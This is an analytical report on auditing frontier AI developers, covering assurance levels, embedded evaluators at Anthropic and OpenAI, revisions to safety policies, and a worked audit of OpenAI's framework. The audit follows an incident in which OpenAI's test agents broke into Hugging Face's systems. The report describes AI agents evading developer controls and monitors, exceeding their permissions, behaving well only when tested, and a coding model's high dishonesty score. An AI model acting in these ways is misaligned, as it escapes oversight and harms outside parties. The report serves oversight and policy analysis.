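Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed proposal for this kind of work in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January. They want outside auditors with deep and secure access to nonpublic information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and to judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. Several of the 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, so the proposal would create more work for their employers.

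The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- intentional misuse
- unintended behavior, which includes loss of control
- information security, such as the theft of model weights
- harms that emerge from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models and systems, computing hardware and governance, because an accurate finding about one part can lead to a wrong conclusion about the company. They describe four ways this can happen, all of which apply to agents. An auditor might test the public product while staff use an internal tool with much broader permissions. The company might give an agent a new tool after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still do harm as part of a system that chains many actions together. And thieves might copy the model from a research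 server even if the public service is well protected.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The costs are the authors' own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, its visible reasoning, some internal documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
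| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, computing records, decision records, and interviews across several teams | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system, process or decision | Most concealment, and major training runs the company has not disclosed | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
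| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. They could read the hypothetical monitoring procedure and confirm that it exists, but would have little basis for saying that the company follows it. Checking whether a company keeps a commitment about agents therefore requires AAL-2 or higher. Even at AAL-2, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

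Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those whose systems were within three months of the best at some point in the past year. In January, they judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

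The recommendation seems too cautious for companies that use powerful agents internally. Most of what could go wrong there depends on daily practice, which AAL-1 barely covers, and $1 million is very little for a company that can afford to train these models. The shortage of qualified people is a better reason than cost to start at a low level.

The proposal also sets out how auditors should stay independent. Lead auditors should own no direct stake in the company, and other team members should disclose theirs. Auditing firms should keep audits separate from consulting, and people moving between a developer and an auditor should wait before working on the other side. Payment should never depend on the findings. But an auditor who wants to be hired again may still soften them, so Brundage and colleagues want the industry to move away from having companies choose and pay their own auditors.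 They asked for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

The proposal also recommends that auditors avoid depending heavily on any one client. Other industries often consider it risky for one client to provide more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each below 15%, and there may not be seven willing to pay. The proposal acknowledges this problem and suggests that AI might need a higher limit. It also recommends an official body to oversee the auditors, like the one the US created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

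If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against the claim being checked. For the invented commitment, a refusal to hand over computing bills would count against the claim that the company monitors every agent.

### An audit team inside the company

A company's own auditors can watch a control all year, unlike outside auditors, who are there only temporarily. Internal audit is a standard function in banks and listed companies, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how an AI developer could set one up. The chief audit executive, who heads the team, reports directly to the board and proposes a plan of what to audit. The board approves the plan, so the managers whose work is under review don't control what gets audited.

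The team could audit at three levels:

- **Models:** whether dangerous-ability tests reflect real behavior and safeguards resist attack. These audits give the most direct evidence about the danger, but they cost the most, can hold up releases and go out of date fastest.
- **Systems:** whether access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response work in live use. Cost and disruption are moderate, and ordinary IT auditors have many of the necessary skills.
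- **Governance:** who can approve, escalate or override a decision. These audits are cheapest and stay valid longest.

The invented commitment belongs mostly at the system level. An internal team could repeat the decoy test every month, which few outside auditors could do. The team could also start without an expert in model behavior, and such experts are scarce.

Gomez and colleagues favor having a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. A fully in-house team exposes fewer secrets than an entirely outside one but raises more doubts about independence. More frequent audits keep the findings current but take up more of the developers' time.

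Internal audit has two weaknesses that better design can't fully remove. The company pays the auditors, and the public may never see their reports. Brundage and colleagues think internal audit isn't independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. Gomez and colleagues also cite concerns that an internal audit team might not stay independent in a fast-moving, founder-run company, where the board may be reluctant to confront the chief executive.

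Internal and outside audits work best together. Internal auditors can test a control often, and outside auditors can repeat a sample of those tests, read the unedited reports that go to the board, and publish what they find. If the internal team reports twelve successful decoy tests but the outside team's first decoy goes unnoticed, the board has reason to question both the control and the internal team's testing.

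### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Anthropic had already let METR do so. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

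In October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A Ukrainian news report by Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

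OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their assignments. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and a second METR assessment would test the company's monitors. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers watch and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for those researchers, so, as Mowshowitz points out, the arrangement looks more like contract work than an audit.

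Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explain their own terms, so they can be compared with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff or time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Models, safety practices, risk management and incidents | Whether models try to subvert controls in training, tests or internal use, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
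| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other nonpublic information |
| Other limits on publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | What employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
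| What the assessor can say about the limits | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions |

METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly better for an audit than Transluce's. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because a company may run its own agents on a model for months before releasing it. But the unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so directors could still act on what the public can't see.

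Assessors' contact with staff is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who knows about an unmonitored tool might well stay silent under that rule. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

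In September, more than a hundred researchers and leaders of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for independent evaluators with full editorial control, several organizations with different expertise, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged staff. It would allow a time-limited redaction process only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI's right to request the removal of "other non-public information" from Transluce's report is broader than these grounds.

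OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published. This is one of the principles it released in September, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. It makes less sense for a broken promise, because reporting that a company left agents unmonitored last month doesn't help anyone attack it.

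Good terms don't guarantee a report that outsiders can check. METR's November report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December. White declined to provide the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

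Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing details of how to speed up AI progress could increase the danger. But sending a report to a parliamentary committee in confidence is different from publishing it. A second evaluator could also read the redacted evidence and confirm or dispute METR's conclusion without revealing the details.

An earlier exercise had fewer problems with secrecy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk from agents inside the companies. The summary begins by stating that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions. Auditors should include a statement like that in every audit, or say that they can't make one.

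### What the law requires of auditors

These arrangements are voluntary, and state laws do little yet to replace them. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to describe in detail how they handle outside assessment, but does not require a yearly audit. A developer could meet that requirement by describing very limited outside assessment in detail.

The yearly audits that begin in Illinois in 2028 will test for substantial compliance, a standard that will be hard to apply to promises about agents. Suppose a company promised to monitor every agent and covered 99.9% of sessions, but missed the ones in which agents could change the monitoring software. Few people would call that substantial compliance, and an auditor would need AAL-2 evidence just to learn which sessions the company missed.

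In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills about AI auditors. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to designate private organizations that would certify AI models. In an early version, a developer could use the certificate as a defense if someone sued over harm the model had caused. AB 1405, as introduced, required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and gave the public a way to report their misconduct. Legislators amended both bills before passing them, so auditors should work from the enacted texts.

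Neither bill, in its early form, required developers to undergo an audit. A legal defense gives companies a reason to seek certification, but also to choose whichever organization grants it most easily. A public register of auditors makes that choice more visible, though enrollment alone doesn't show that an auditor is any good.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

People can disagree about compliance even when every relevant fact is public. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that limited deployment to systems with a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it believes to be true. The same month, it released a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1. The model card reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, but xAI held that the limit did not apply.

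There is a case for xAI's position. A company might reasonably decide that a coding tool needs a different test, because MASK tests what a model tells people in conversation and a programmer mostly wants working code.

But the framework set the limit for deploying a system and made no exception for coding models. On a plain reading, xAI broke its commitment. The exception also makes little sense for agents, which report on their own work. A coding agent could do real damage by lying about whether its tests passed or whether it changed the production database. If MASK was the wrong test for such a model, xAI needed a better one before release.

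Internal evidence would help establish how serious the breach was. An auditor would ask when someone decided that the limit didn't apply, who approved the decision, and whether any written rule said which models were exempt. The decision looks like the result of a badly drafted framework if it came before the test, but like an excuse if it came after staff saw the 71.9% score. The auditor would also ask what xAI did to reduce the risk from a model it knew had scored so badly.

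The limit was weak anyway, because a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would have passed. The dispute predates California's law, but if a large developer made the same choice now, a court might have to decide whether an unwritten exception counts.

### Too few auditors, too close, with outdated methods

The harshest criticism of the new arrangements is about independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants. Anthropic can also take away any authority METR has over it.

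Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can ask its examiners to leave. There is some evidence that METR is independent, since it disputed Anthropic's public wording, disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted, and took no payment. But a company is more likely to invite an evaluator back if it found the last report tolerable, and outsiders can't tell how much this affects what the evaluator chooses to investigate. Only a law that guarantees evaluators access would remove this problem.

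Social ties are harder to avoid, because most people who understand these models well have worked at the companies or know people who do. Strict rules now would exclude many of the available experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which people with recent ties work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor who has none.

Auditors are scarce enough that METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect the public's view of two leading developers at once. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Together that is about $400 million a year, which would pay for 400 audits at the lowest AAL-2 price, but money can't quickly produce the people to carry them out. Accenture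 also helps businesses deploy AI, so it has its own reasons to want the technology to look safe.

The third objection is that audits are too slow for the pace of model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI will last about 120 days, so a new model could well arrive before it finishes. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders should follow models through training and internal use, because tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier.

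That helps with timing, but nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a model behaves well only because it has recognized a test. Auditors can verify more about the company's controls than about the reasons for a model's behavior. They already know how to check whether an engineer can suspend an agent at three in the morning, and they can do so without knowing why the agent misbehaved.

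## Auditing again when the policy or the model changes

An audit covers one version of a policy and one generation of models, and both change quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, an average of one every five weeks. If an audit had begun in late February and taken four months, three newer versions would have been published by the time it finished.

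A new version of a policy rarely requires a completely new audit. It is usually quicker to compare the two texts and grade only the statements that changed.

### Comparing two versions

The auditor takes each statement in the old version, looks for its counterpart in the new one, and marks the pair:

- **Kept:** the developer has the same duty, even if the wording differs.
- **Strengthened:** the developer has to do more, do it sooner, or do it in more situations.
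- **Weakened:** the developer has to do less, or has more ways out.
- **Moved:** the statement is now in another part of the policy or in another document.
- **Removed:** the new version has no counterpart.

Software that highlights edits can help, but it can't assign the marks. Between versions 3.0 and 3.4, Anthropic renamed one category of risk from "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" to "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" but kept the definition, so the right mark is "kept". A moved statement needs a second mark, because moving a promise to a list of recommendations can make it non-binding even if its wording stays the same.

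The auditor also records the company's reason for each change, or "none given", and how soon the old rule would have applied. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that companies had weakened without explanation. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop, and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that month. Changes made just before a rule takes effect deserve the closest reading, though the timing doesn't prove a bad motive, because people tend to reread a rule when it is about to matter.

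### Anthropic's policy from version 2.2 to version 3.4

Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of its smaller revisions, but its version history in May listed none for version 3.0, which rewrote the whole policy. An auditor has to match that version's text to the earlier policy by hand. This table compares the policies on six subjects that matter for agents and internal deployment, using Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and version 3.4, which is still in force.

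| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Mark since 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Pause training or withdraw a model if safeguards fall short | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Same, but Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in others | Weakened |
| Misaligned goals | Once a model can replace an entry-level researcher, explain how Anthropic has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | Report the level of risk; a strong argument for safety is a recommendation to the industry | Same | Moved and weakened |
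| Long tasks done alone | Once a model can do a wide range of 2–8 hour software tasks, begin testing for automated research | Absent | Absent | Removed |
| Theft of a model that greatly speeds up AI research | Security against state-level attackers, at minimum | Such security is a recommendation to the industry; Anthropic plans research projects | Same | Moved and weakened |
| Models used only internally | Anthropic expects to share test details with the US government | Publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model adds significant risk | Same deadline, but fewer kinds of risk count | Strengthened |
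| Monitoring of AI development | A possible part of the explanation about misaligned goals | Log all critical work and have AI analyze the logs | Same | New, but not binding |

The promise in the last row to log all critical work is a public goal, although Anthropic words it as "We will". According to a footnote, this column only summarizes commitments made elsewhere. This one comes from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". An auditor who graded the sentence without reading the footnote would call it binding.

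Goals of this kind can still produce results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. The page keeps the goal's original wording and target date, so readers can check the result against them. But the goal concerned chemical and biological weapons, so readers can learn little from it about how well Anthropic monitors its own agents.

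On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy dropped that threshold and the explanation about misaligned goals that it would have required. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for each substantially more capable model, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day of the determination. The new Risk Reports are also due every three to six months, whether or not a model crosses a threshold. But the policy no longer requires Anthropic to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, because Anthropic can now comply by reporting a risk that is too high.

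Comparing only neighboring versions of a policy would hide the trend in its rules for long tasks. Under Anthropic's original 2023 policy, a model that could replicate itself and adapt on its own automatically triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this rule into a "checkpoint" that triggered more testing, explaining that such abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not need the stricter safeguards. Anthropic removed the checkpoint in February 2026 and did not mention it when announcing the new version. The removal may have been harmless, since one purpose of the checkpoint was to get ASL-3 security ready and Anthropic had done that. Still, because a binding rule about autonomous agents can disappear in steps like these, auditors should compare each new version with the oldest one as well as the last one.

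The duty to report on internal models is an improvement, but its timing has a weakness. The 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that a model adds significant risk, not when staff start using it, so an agent could work inside the company for weeks before they begin.

Even minor revisions can expand or reduce scrutiny. In version 3.2 of its policy, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In version 3.4, it cut the guaranteed audience for fully unredacted reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

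### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic's main argument for rewriting its policy is that one company can't control the total risk from AI. If it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also found its thresholds more ambiguous than expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

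Anthropic added that governments had acted slowly and that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Much of the criticism concerns broken trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz collects evidence that Anthropic employees had presented the old policy as binding. One of them, Evan Hubinger, told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. People decided whether to support or work at Anthropic based partly on these assurances. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should answer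 for breaking its promise.

Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had expected a more favorable political environment, and that the new commitments offer more transparency that outsiders can verify. Mowshowitz is unpersuaded and concludes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". That goes too far, because Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report at least every six months, and failing to do so would plainly break that commitment. But the firm commitments are now mostly about reporting, and the critics are largely right about limits to the risk itself.

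The old limits were also less binding than many people believed. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, that this made every commitment conditional in principle. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if competitors' safeguards fell short, but now it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

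This difference matters because Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and the footnote would have covered that situation if it arose. The better argument for the rewrite is that if crossing a threshold forces a company to pause or spend heavily, the company has an incentive to decide that it hasn't crossed it. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more positively, partly because they prefer an honest policy to promises that a company won't keep. They also note that Anthropic removed any mention of cyber operations from the new version without giving a reason. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such operations are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, a view that is harder to defend after a year in which agents broke into real systems.

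### The threshold and pause of November 2026

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told US securities regulators it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. The disclosure fits the incentive argument that a company will admit crossing a threshold more readily when the admission does it less harm. But it is weak evidence, because the admission came in a prospectus, and a company can be sued for leaving important facts out of one.

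The wording of the threshold affected what Anthropic could decide. Version 2.2 covered progress that Anthropic "observed or projected". In version 3.0, the test was whether a model could fit two years of progress into one, which made it harder to count a model that didn't exist yet. By version 3.4, the test again included progress that Anthropic expects.

The July revision also narrowed the threshold. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools doubled it back to normal. AI would be responsible for half of all progress, yet the threshold would not be met because the overall pace hadn't risen. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture progress that feeds on itself and accelerates. That aim is coherent, but an auditor who wants to know how much the company depends on its agents would need a different measure. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks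 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July, a week after the revision, was low. However, it thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Under version 2.2, a model that crossed the comparable threshold would have needed security against state-level attackers at minimum. The consequences are less clear under version 3.4. Some duties, including outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, apply only to a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold. But Anthropic's system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, reports with some uncertainty that the model has not crossed it. Zinner notes that both documents can be right, since one describes a model and the other the company's expected progress. An auditor should ask Anthropic in writing which duties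 it now considers active.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This counts against the view that Anthropic would never hold back after dropping its promise to pause. Mowshowitz had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic paused for a long time at significant cost, and it is too early to know whether this pause will qualify. For agents, it matters more whether staff can still put unreleased models to work inside the company, which a pause in general release wouldn't prevent.

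### Other companies and California's rule

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained thresholds that were gone from the final text that August, although the final text did limit dishonesty on the MASK benchmark. A company doesn't break a promise by changing a draft. But anyone who had praised the draft for its thresholds needed to read the final version, and an auditor who started with the final version would not have known that xAI had considered stricter rules.

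OpenAI can change its safeguards without changing its policy. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework, which it is now rewriting, allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

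The last condition is stronger than anything in Anthropic's old footnote, which did not require Anthropic to keep better safeguards than the competitor. The condition is still a low bar if the competitor has almost no safeguards, and OpenAI itself makes all of the judgments about whether the conditions are met. An auditor should check for a public acknowledgment at each review, because comparing the policy texts would show no change.

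California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material", require the justification to be convincing, or stop a developer from weakening its commitments. It does make silently removing a commitment riskier, because a developer that gives no reason for a material change breaks the law.

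However, the rule may not apply to Anthropic's better-known document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes that policy as voluntary and handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework. If only the framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic could weaken the policy without having to justify the change to the state. So an auditor needs to compare successive versions of both documents and note any commitment that appears only in the policy.

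### Keeping a policy revisable

Companies need to be able to change their policies for poorly understood hazards. Anthropic found that testing every three months pushed its teams to run evaluations quickly instead of improving them. A company that could never revise such a rule would waste effort on bad tests, and it would probably write vaguer rules from the start to avoid committing itself to bad ones.

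But the people who revise a policy usually work for the company that would bear the cost of following it. Each change may have a sensible reason, yet after several changes, little in the policy may still bind the company. Amodei touches on this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. If a company can rewrite its policy at any time, the policy mostly records what the company is willing to do now.

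One compromise is to make weakening a policy harder than strengthening it. A company could adopt stricter rules at once, but before relaxing one it would have to publish its reasons, wait 60 days, and get the consent of a body that doesn't run the business. Anthropic's board approves all changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it doesn't need the Trust's consent. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to publish each new version before it took effect, but since version 3.0 it can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

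A waiting period would sometimes keep a bad rule in force for two months. That seems acceptable in most cases, and the company could ask for an exception when the old rule was causing danger. People would also disagree about which changes weaken the policy, much as coders disagree. Two independent readers could classify the changes before the company sees their verdicts.

### When to audit again under the same text

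A policy can become inadequate without anyone editing it, because the auditor's verdict depended on facts about the models and how the company used them. Four kinds of event should prompt a new look:

| Event | What it can invalidate |
|---|---|
| A new model | Test results, and any argument that the model is unable to do something |
| Access to a new tool | Judgments about what harm an agent could do and how quickly |
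| Many more agents | Estimates of how many failures get past the monitors, and of whether staff can keep up |
| An incident or near miss | The assumption that a particular control works, and sometimes the verdict on compliance |

The third event is the easiest to overlook because nothing about any single agent has changed. In the earlier example, a company's monitors miss one break-in a month, the most it will tolerate. If the company runs ten times as many agents on similar work, the same monitors miss ten a month, so the safeguard is no longer adequate even though every test result is still accurate.

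New tools can have an equally large effect. An auditor might accept a 30-minute delay before review for an agent that only drafts documents. If the company then lets the agent send email, the agent could pass customer records to an outsider in seconds, and the delay would no longer be acceptable.

Developers' own triggers cover these events unevenly. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic has to publish a new analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Giving a model a new tool does not automatically trigger one. Risk Reports also cover internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research, but there is no further trigger if a company already doing such research starts running many more agents.

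Incidents at other companies are also a reason to audit again. The break-in at Hugging Face involved OpenAI's agents, but any developer that lets models in training use tools could have the same weakness. The auditor should find out which control failed and whether the company under audit relies on a similar one.

Repeating the whole audit after each of these events would be expensive and usually unnecessary. If the auditor wrote down the assumption behind each verdict, they need to recheck only the verdicts that relied on a fact that has changed. If an agent were given a new email tool, for example, the auditor would recheck the verdicts on access and response time but not the one on who appoints the safety committee. The company can help by promising to tell the auditor about such changes in advance. Otherwise, the auditor may learn of a new tool only after an agent has misused it.

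## A worked audit of OpenAI's policy before and after its agents' break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident suits a worked audit because outsiders can read OpenAI's policy at the time, two long accounts of the attack, and OpenAI's statements about what it changed afterward.

The eight statements audited here come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI still calls that framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. At the time of the July break-in, OpenAI also had a newer framework, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. It defines loss of control to include a model "evading the controls" of its developer, which describes the break-in well.

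The audit assesses whether OpenAI kept each statement and, using the six tests for adequacy, whether keeping it would have been enough. It gives no overall score, because eight statements chosen for their relevance to agents are weak evidence about the rest of the policy.

Hindsight is the main danger in this audit, because anyone who knows what happened in July will notice the gaps the attack exposed and may overlook others. The judgments in the first table are therefore based only on the policy's text, and the second table shows which gaps critics had named before the attack. These precautions only partly correct for hindsight, because whoever picks the statements already knows what happened.

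### Eight statements about agents

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two groups. It measures "tracked" abilities, such as cybersecurity, and prepares safeguards for them. It mostly just studies "research" abilities, which include acting alone over long periods and undermining safeguards. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can measure it, among other conditions, so even a severe hazard may get research instead of safeguards if it is poorly understood.

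| Statement | Who acts | Trigger | How firmly it binds | Hazard | Evidence to look for | Verdict on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misalignment safeguards:** require safeguards against a misaligned model | The Safety Advisory Group assesses them | High cyber capability and "large-scale internal deployment" | Firm, with an undefined trigger | Evading oversight | Internal Safeguards Report | Inadequate: may leave out tests |
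| **Security controls:** limit access, isolate workloads, keep staff on call day and night | OpenAI | High capability, including during development | Firm | Theft, intrusion, exceeding permissions | Access records and security audits | Partly adequate: good controls, written mainly with human intruders in mind |
| **Halt at Critical:** stop development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level | Not stated | A model reaches Critical cyber capability | Firm | Misuse and autonomous attacks | Not stated | Partly adequate: OpenAI decides what starts and ends the halt |
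| **Safeguards during development:** add safeguards whatever the release plans | Not stated | OpenAI finds or forecasts Critical capability | Firm | Misalignment and malicious people | Not stated | Inadequate: specifies no safeguards |
| **Development checkpoint:** apply the framework to a model still in development | OpenAI; the advisory group settles unclear cases | OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk before release | Discretionary | Any tracked risk | Internal forecasts | Inadequate: no default if the forecast is wrong |
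| **Undermining safeguards:** make the safety argument hold up against a model that deceives or sabotages | Not stated | High or Critical capability, and OpenAI discovers such behavior | Discretionary: a "potential response" | Evading oversight, collusion with monitors | Safeguards Report | Inadequate: the discovery does not stop anything |
| **Review of failing safeguards:** check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient | Not stated | "Reasonable evidence" that safeguards are not working | Firm, but only requires a review | All | Not stated | Inadequate: no deadline, and no pause during the review |
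| **Final decisions:** leadership decides after hearing the advisory group | The chief executive or a designee; the board may reverse the decision | A deployment | Firm about who has authority | All | Decision records | Inadequate: names nobody who must stop a test |

OpenAI had foreseen much of the problem. Its policy's entry on cybersecurity warns that models able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. An appendix lists sensible safeguards, such as restricting internet access and logging every action in a database that nobody can edit. But OpenAI calls the list illustrative, so it did not have to use any of them.

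To learn how dangerous a model could be, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses requests and gives it the best available tools. The framework also doesn't specify how to contain the model during these tests, apart from a general call to isolate workloads. It therefore calls for hazardous tests without making anyone responsible for their safety.

### The warnings and the attack

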